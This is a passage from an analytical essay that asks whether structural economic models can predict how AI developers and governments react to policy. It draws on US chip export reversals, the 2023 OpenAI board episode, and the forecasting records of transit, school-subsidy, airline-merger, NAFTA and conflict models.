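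The reasons officials gave also changed. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". In July 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack", as quoted in Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

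The change of president explains some of this, but not the timing. Trump's first major decision on chips for China was to tighten the controls, and he reversed it three months later with the same commerce secretary in office. Individual advisers also seem to have changed their emphasis. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who in April 2025 described broad concern about what could happen to chips "once they are physically inside" China. Krishnan has also written that "Winning the AI race = market share", and the administration later approved a stronger chip than the one it had blocked. Personnel changes may have contributed, since Trump removed his national security adviser in May 2025 and cut the adviser's staff.

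### How far a fixed goal can stretch

In the earlier example, a year's chip sales to China were worth (1 − 2w) billion dollars to an American government that counted each dollar of Chinese gain as a loss of w dollars. If that government bans the sales in April and allows them in July, its w must be at least 0.5 in April and at most 0.5 in July. Unless something else changed in between, a fixed goal fits both decisions only if w is exactly 0.5.

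But China had also restricted its exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need, and American officials described the H20 sales as part of the deal to get the magnets back. Suppose the magnets were worth 400 million dollars to the United States and cost China nothing to supply. Allowing the sales was then worth 1.4 − 2w billion dollars, and any w between 0.5 and 0.7 fits both decisions.

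A fixed goal can also explain the charge on the H200. If the United States takes 250 million dollars of China's gain, the sales are worth 1.25 − 1.75w billion dollars to it, which is positive for any w below 0.71. A government with a w of 0.6 would ban unconditional sales but permit them in exchange for magnets or a fee, without changing its goal.

This does not help a forecaster much, because one can nearly always find a suitable constraint after the fact. In early 2025, someone who knew that w was 0.6 would still have had to foresee the dispute over magnets in order to predict the July reversal. A w of 0.6 also implies that the Biden administration should have liked the idea of a fee, which it never tried. (The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be part of the reason.)

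The order of June 2026 does not fit the goal of market share. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and customers in allied countries lost access without warning. This gave allies a reason to look for other suppliers, even though the administration was selling chips to China to keep foreigners on American technology. The administration probably also cared about security, and gave it more weight for models that could carry out cyberattacks than for chips. A policy model would need to include both goals and the rate at which officials trade one for the other.

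### One player or many

The reversals are easier to understand if the government is not a single player. The political scientist Graham Allison made this argument in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), which explains the 1962 crisis in three ways. The first treats each government as a rational individual. The second treats it as a set of organisations that follow routines. For example, Soviet crews laid out missile sites in Cuba in the standard pattern, which helped American analysts recognise them. The third, bureaucratic politics, treats a decision as the result of bargaining among officials who want different things, partly because they hold different jobs. The result may be something none of them would have chosen.

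Chip policy has involved a good deal of such bargaining. Phenomenal World describes a split in the White House between national security experts and allies of the technology industry, and reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, personally persuaded Trump to drop the H20 ban. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes a three-way standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry. A former official said that divisions within the administration probably led to the withdrawal of the draft rule in February 2026.

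The remote-access rule of November 2026 is an unusually clear case. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a specialist who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. Politics may have mattered as well as security. The House had passed a bill with the same aim by 369 votes to 22 in January, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight.

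Suppose that security officials have a w of 0.8, officials close to the industry have a w of 0.2, and the government's w is the average of the two, weighted by each group's influence. If the security officials have 60% of the influence, w is 0.56 and the government bans the sales. If they have 40%, w is 0.44 and the government allows the sales. The policy reverses although neither group's goals have changed, so a forecaster would have to predict who gains influence.

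Stephen Krasner objected to Allison in 1972 that presidents choose their officials and decide which of them to listen to, so the president's own goals matter most. Huang's success in persuading Trump supports this. Krasner's argument suggests modelling the president instead of the state, but a president whom one executive can persuade is not much easier to predict than a committee.

Companies, like governments, do not always hold the fixed goals that models assign them. In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Formally, the board had full authority and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of the company's employees also stood to make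 money from a planned share sale that valued it at about 86 billion dollars. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed the letter too. Altman was back within a week, and three of the four directors lost their seats. A model that assigned OpenAI its board's goals would have predicted Altman's dismissal but not his return.

Employees may now want something different. Mills reports, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, others want training to stop, and several fear that executives will put profit first. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the report does not show how common these views are. But OpenAI's staff have already overturned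 one board decision, and Anthropic's founders may need their employees' votes to overrule the trust. If enough employees opposed a release, a forecast based only on the executives' goals could be wrong.

### When a policy changes the goal

A policy can also change people's goals, as the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They spent 20 weeks studying ten day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes collected their children late and kept a teacher waiting. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under three dollars, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres rose and settled at almost twice its earlier level, while at the other four it did not change. When the six centres abolished the fine twelve weeks later, the number stayed at the higher level.

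Gneezy and Rustichini suggest two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher until the fine turned extra time into something they could buy. Or they may have feared an unknown penalty, such as losing their child's place, until they learned that the centre would do no worse than charge 10 shekels. Only the first explanation involves a change in the parents' goals, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two. Under either explanation, a model that only added the fine to parents' existing reasons to be on time would fail.

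Suppose that skipping a safety test costs a developer 50 million dollars in resignations, because its staff think it is wrong. The government then introduces a fine of 20 million for skipping the test. A structural model that holds the staff's attitudes fixed predicts that the cost will rise to 70 million and that the developer will skip fewer tests. But if the staff come to see the fine as an ordinary business expense and stop resigning, the cost falls to 20 million and the developer skips more tests. A fine above 50 million would still work, so the effect is most worrying for small fines. A penalty of three annual budgets, as in the first example, should be large enough to avoid it. Laws can also strengthen a norm, for example by giving safety staff a stronger position in arguments with their managers.

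Macroeconomists have also found that supposedly fixed parameters can change. Many macroeconomic models assume that a firm has a fixed chance of being able to change its price in any quarter. Prices last a year on average if the chance is 25%, and six months if it is 50%. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez let such parameters drift over time in a model of the American economy and found that prices were less rigid when inflation was high. Since monetary policy affects inflation, a central bank that used the model to choose a policy could change the parameter by carrying out that policy.

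The firms' goals had probably not changed. Firms have more reason to revise their prices when inflation is high, but the model represented that decision with a constant. Gan's κ, the sensitivity of the contest to speed, may have the same weakness. It summarises how customers and investors reward a lead, and they might reward a lead less if a law prevented the leader from using it.

### The modellers' best reply

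Modellers can accept most of this and still defend their method. Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that one should judge a theory by its predictions, not the realism of its assumptions. An expert billiards player makes shots as if he had solved the equations of motion, and a model that assumes he has will predict his shots well. In the same way, firms may behave as if they maximised profit, whatever their managers think they are doing. Competition makes this more likely, because firms that fall too far short of maximum profit run out of money. The economist Armen Alchian made a similar argument in 1950.

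For developers, this defence is strongest where decisions are frequent and mistakes quickly cost money, as with pricing, hiring and buying computing power. It also fits OpenAI's history. Anyone who assumed that the company wanted to grow would have predicted its changes in corporate structure since 2019 better than someone who relied on its founding statement. Investors do some of the selecting before customers do, because a developer that cannot raise billions of dollars does not reach the frontier.

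Competition constrains a developer much less once it has enough money. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's filing that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. That would cover losses of $5 billion a quarter for more than six years, and the founders' votes protect them from shareholders who would rather have the profit. However, Anthropic has also committed to about $800 billion of computing power, six times its cash. It can afford a costly delay to one model, but probably not years of slow growth. It is therefore safer to assume profit-seeking when forecasting its spending over several years than when forecasting whether it will hold back a dangerous model next month.

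Survival and profit are also different goals. In Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's model in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999), a firm that maximises the value of its payouts to shareholders is certain to fail eventually, because it pays out money it would need in bad times. Firms that keep more money in reserve can survive indefinitely, so after long enough almost none of the survivors are profit maximisers. An AI race might likewise favour developers that care about speed for its own sake and accept losses that a profit-seeking company would avoid.

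Kenneth Waltz applied the argument from competition to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), but great powers rarely disappear. Competition did not stop the United States from reversing its export policy on Nvidia's H20 chip within three months.

Friedman's test also requires checkable predictions. Lucas objected that a model's success under old policies is no evidence of how well it will predict behaviour under a new one. This applies even if a simple objective predicted developers' behaviour well while nothing limited their speed. The relevant evidence is how well the model predicted behaviour when the forecast was made before the policy changed.

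## How well such models have predicted policy responses in other fields

There are almost no structural forecasts of policy responses in AI to compare with outcomes. Economists have made such comparisons in other fields since the 1970s, and the forecasts have ranged from very accurate to no better than guessing. A forecast could fail because the model assumed the wrong objective, because it left out a response, or because an event unrelated to the policy changed the outcome.

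### Commuters and parents

In the early 1970s the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) was under construction around San Francisco. Before it opened, the economist Daniel McFadden surveyed commuters and modelled how each chose between a car and a bus. In a model of this kind, each way of travelling has a score that falls with every minute and every dollar the trip costs. The chance that a commuter chooses it is

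exp(its score) / (the sum of exp(score) over all the options)

A forecaster can estimate how much people dislike extra travel time and expense from their choices between cars and buses, then use the timetable and fares of a new train to score it. In an invented example, each minute subtracts 0.05 points and each dollar subtracts 0.25. A 30-minute drive that costs $4 scores −2.5 and a 50-minute bus ride that costs $2 scores −3, so 62% of commuters drive and 38% take the bus. A new 40-minute train that costs $3 scores −2.75 and attracts 33% of commuters.

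In ACCESS Magazine (2002), McFadden sets the forecast beside the choices commuters made in 1975:

| Journeys to work | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of these journeys. McFadden admits in ACCESS Magazine that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. The formula may explain part of the second error, because it assumes that a new option takes the same fraction from every old one (in the example, a third of the drivers and a third of the bus passengers), but a train resembles a bus more than a car. The errors happened to cancel out for BART. Few later forecasts for other American railways came close, according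 to another article in ACCESS Magazine, although all the forecasters could have used McFadden's method.

A Mexican programme called PROGRESA allowed a stricter test. From 1998 it paid poor families in 320 villages to send their children to school, while 186 similar villages, chosen by lot, received nothing. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, fitted a model of parents' decisions only to families that were not receiving payments, and then forecast what the payments would do. (The final version is Wolpin and Todd (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*.)

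No family in these data had ever received a school subsidy, but many children could earn wages, and wages varied. If a child could earn 100 pesos a week, sending the child to school costs the family 100 pesos a week. If parents value every peso about equally, as Todd and Wolpin's estimates imply, a weekly subsidy of 40 pesos should have the same effect on their choice as a fall in the child's wage from 100 pesos to 60.

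For girls aged 12 to 15, the model predicted that the subsidy would raise attendance by 10.1 percentage points. The experiment found a rise of between 7.9 and 10.3 points, depending on the comparison. The model predicted a similar rise for boys, but the experiment found a smaller one that was usually indistinguishable from zero. The model may have misrepresented parents' goals for their sons, or the difference may be due to chance. The test covered only landless families, and among all families the effect on boys was about as large as on girls.

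Todd and Wolpin's model also held children's wages fixed, although wages would probably rise if a national programme took many children out of work. Their test is less demanding than McFadden's in one way, because they made their forecast years after the payments began, when the results were already available.

Todd and Wolpin describe two earlier tests that compared structural models with simpler ones. When an American firm offered older workers a bonus to retire, a structural model fitted to earlier data predicted the departures better than a reduced-form one. In a study of young men's careers, the structural model forecast white-collar work better than the simpler model but blue-collar work worse.

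### Airlines and trade agreements

Airlines are more like AI developers, because there are few of them and each watches the others' prices. To forecast how a merger will change fares, economists estimate how passengers switch airlines when fares change. Suppose an airline raises a fare and loses ten passengers, four of them to an airline it is about to buy. After the merger it keeps those four, so raising the fare costs it less. Economists assume that every airline sets the fare that maximises its profit given the others' fares, both before and after the merger.

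Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, compared such forecasts with what happened after five American mergers in the 1980s:

| Merger | Forecast rise in fares | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| Northwest and Republic | 19.8% | 7.2% |
| TWA and Ozark | 20.8% | 16.0% |
| Continental and People Express | 6.4% | 29.4% |
| Delta and Western | 7.6% | 11.8% |
| USAir and Piedmont | 12.7% | 20.3% |

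The average forecast, 13%, was not far from the average outcome, 17%, but the merger with the smallest predicted price rise had the largest actual one. The forecasts would therefore have badly misled an official deciding which merger to block. *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation* (Peters 2003), an earlier version of the study, found that new competitors and changes in demand explained little of the error, and that most of it came from changes in the airlines' costs or in how they competed. In the final version, Peters concludes that departures from the assumed conduct played an important part. The airlines may still have wanted profit, but they did not compete for it in the way the model assumed. AI race models make the same kind of assumption when they are solved for a Nash equilibrium.

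The trade models that economists used to forecast the effects of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994, did worse. Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, found that three of the most prominent ones "drastically underestimated" its effect on trade. Shikher, in *Predicting the Effects of NAFTA*, gives figures for one of the better early models, by Drusilla Brown, Alan Deardorff and Robert Stern, and for a newer model of Shikher's own. All of them are changes relative to national income:

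| | 1992 forecast | Shikher's later model | Actual change, 1989–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian exports | 4% | 45% | 67% |
| Canadian imports | 4% | 37% | 58% |
| Mexican exports | 51% | 130% | 120% |
| Mexican imports | 34% | 58% | 64% |
| US exports | 3% | 24% | 39% |
| US imports | 2% | 18% | 46% |

Some of the actual growth had causes other than NAFTA, so nobody should expect the forecasts to match it perfectly. But the models also did badly at the easier task of predicting which industries would grow most. Kehoe's *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms* reports a correlation of −0.12 between one model's forecasts for Mexico's imports from its neighbours and the actual changes, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. That model predicted that chemical imports would fall by 3%, but they rose by 219%.

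Kehoe and Shikher disagree about the cause. Kehoe argues that the models wrongly assumed trade would grow most in goods that countries already traded heavily. After a trade agreement, the biggest growth comes from hundreds of goods that countries had barely traded. A simple reduced-form rule that predicts more growth in industries with many such goods has a correlation of 0.47 with the same data, but Kehoe and colleagues devised it only after the event.

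Shikher attributes the errors mostly to the numbers that went into the models. The early model used an elasticity of about 3, which means that buyers switch between suppliers fairly reluctantly, while Shikher uses 8.28. If a tariff cut makes foreign goods 10% cheaper, purchases of them rise relative to domestic goods by about 37% with an elasticity of 3 and 139% with 8.28. This difference explains much of the error in the size of the predicted changes. For the errors across industries, Shikher mostly blames poor data about trade barriers other than tariffs. Shikher's model used better data that appeared only after NAFTA, but it still failed for trade between Canada and Mexico. Kehoe expected models of Shikher's type, as they then stood, to be little better than the old ones.

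The standard method also performed poorly on newer data. *Quantitative Trade Models* (Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach, 2016) examined four later agreements, such as the one between the United States and Chile, with a model that governments widely use. The model's predictions had an average correlation of zero with the outcome, compared with 0.49 for the simple rule. Outside events cannot fully explain this result. New drilling methods, for instance, greatly increased American petroleum exports to Chile, but Kehoe and colleagues had already excluded petroleum from that comparison. The same family of models had predicted the effects of a 1986 tax reform in Spain well, so the weakness may be specific to trade.

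An export control does roughly the opposite of a trade agreement, so the NAFTA models' record is a reason for caution about Ma and colleagues' forecast for chips. Unlike the NAFTA models, theirs lets technology respond to trade. But the NAFTA models missed growth from almost nothing, and something similar happens when a Chinese buyer loses access to Nvidia's chips and pays a small domestic supplier to improve.

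### Governments, forecast from what experts know

The best-known forecasts of government decisions come from Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, is a different person.) For Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts, experts on a country or an issue list everyone who can influence the decision, and estimate what each wants, how much influence each has and how much each cares. He uses these estimates instead of inferring goals from past behaviour.

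Suppose the question is how freely American companies may sell chips to China, on a scale from 0 (a total ban) to 100 (no limits). An expert might supply these invented numbers:

| Player | Position | Influence | Interest in the issue | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security officials | 10 | 90 | 100% | 90 |
| The president | 60 | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Economic officials | 70 | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Chipmakers | 100 | 40 | 100% | 40 |

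A player's weight is its influence times its interest, and the weights add up to 190. If we add the weights starting from the strictest position, the security officials' 90 is just short of half the total, and the president's 30 brings the sum past half. The first forecast is therefore the president's position, 60.

The model then simulates bargaining. For each pair of players, it calculates whether either expects to gain by pressing the other to move, given the support each could attract and the risks each seems willing to take. Players who expect to lose concede. The model repeats the calculation until no player expects to gain by pushing further, then takes the middle position as its prediction.

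Stanley Feder reviewed the CIA's experience with Policon, a version of the method, in an article that the agency later declassified. He reported that Policon's forecasts and the agency's ordinary analysis were both accurate about 90% of the time, but Policon's forecasts were more specific and predicted the exact outcome about twice as often.

The 90% accuracy reported for Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts is a good result, but it is hard to know how much of it to credit to the model. Many of the forecasts were for the CIA or private clients, so outsiders cannot count all the hits and misses. The 90% figure also comes without a baseline for comparison. If governments usually left policy alone on these issues, always predicting no change would have scored well too.

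The other objection is that the experts may have supplied most of the answer. In the example, if the expert puts the president's interest at 15% instead of 30%, the first forecast drops from 60 to 10. Bueno de Mesquita replies that the model's forecasts sometimes contradict the experts who provided its inputs and turn out to be right. But *The European Union Decides* (2006), by Robert Thomson and colleagues, suggests that the bargaining calculation adds little. In its comparison of models of European Union lawmaking, a plain weighted average of the positions predicted decisions at least as well as more elaborate models, including one based on Bueno de Mesquita's. In the example, that average is 46 and moves by only one point when the president's interest halves.

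Getting the inputs right would be the hard part of modeling chip policy. An expert supplying them in early 2025 would have had to know that Jensen Huang could change the president's position.

### Game theorists, students and role-players

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared forecasts by game theorists with forecasts from unaided judgement and role-playing, using six real disputes whose outcomes the participants did not know. Participants read a description of a dispute. Game theorists and a second group, mostly students using their unaided judgement, then picked the most likely decision from a list. A third group, also mostly students, acted out the dispute, and the decision they reached was their forecast.

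| Dispute | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and a government, over financial support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Two companies, over a distribution plan | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players and team owners, over pay | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Managers of a steel company, over an investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Nurses and hospital management, over pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
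| A drug company's board, over the drug Panalba | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

The game theorists' advantage over unaided judgement comes entirely from the Panalba dispute. *Role Play Works* reports that in the other five disputes, game theorists were right 28% of the time and unaided judges 27%, no better than chance. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) reports a follow-up with eight disputes, in which game theorists were right 31% of the time, unaided judges 32% and role-players 62%. More experience with game theory did not improve accuracy.

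The game theorist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". Six of the game theorists who declined to take part in Green's study thought it wrong to apply game theory to such problems, and four wanted more information. Steven Brams pointed to his own work with Jeffrey Togman on Northern Ireland, and thought its predictions had mostly proved correct.

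Green's own data also suggest that the study tested game theorists' quick judgement more than worked-out models, which is a further defence of game theory. Students who rated the game theorists' explanations gave them an average of 2.2 out of 10 for applying game theory, and the game theorists spent about 40 minutes on each dispute. Only 21 of the 558 people Green first approached took part. The sample of disputes was also small, however many people forecast each one.

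The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (not the Stuart Armstrong of *Racing to the Precipice*) argued instead in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* that the study's design had favoured game theory. He had long promoted role-playing, and four of the six disputes came from his earlier work. Green (2002) replied to the published comments in *Embroiled in a conflict* and held that none of them threatened the case for role-playing.

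Panalba differs from the other disputes because the board had nobody to bargain with. The customers had no part in the decision, and the directors behaved as self-interested people would. An AI developer deciding whether to release a profitable but risky model is in a similar position if its rivals' plans do not affect the decision. Negotiations over a joint slowdown are more like the other five disputes. Some economists expect game theory to work best when a few players know each other well and meet repeatedly, which describes the leading AI developers. But Green points out that both pay disputes and the steel investment also fit that description, and game theorists were right about those cases 34% of the time, against a chance rate of 30%.

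### How AI differs from the successes

The two most accurate forecasts, for BART and for Mexican girls, had conditions in common that AI mostly lacks:

| Condition | Commuters and parents | AI developers and governments |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | Many, each with little effect on the rest | A few, who respond to one another |
| Past choices | Many, at different prices | Few, almost all without binding limits |
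| A known price that resembles the policy | Travel times and fares; children's wages | Chip prices, for a tax on computing power; nothing comparable for a cap on research |
| Evidence to check the forecast | Interviews after the railway opened; villages without payments | Mostly secret |

Even a perfect model predicts a group's response less precisely when the group is small. If each of 1,000 commuters has a 6.3% chance of taking the train, the share who take it will almost certainly be between 4% and 9%. If each of five developers independently has a 60% chance of slowing down under a new rule, three is the most likely number to slow down, but the chance of exactly three is only 35%. If the developers copy one another, the outcome is even harder to predict.

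Some AI policies come closer to the favourable conditions than others. Thousands of businesses rent computing power at prices that change often, so a forecaster could estimate how they would respond to a small tax on it, much as McFadden did with fares. The forecaster would have no such price data for a cap on research at five companies. The cap would also change how the companies compete, which is the kind of change the airline forecasts failed to predict.
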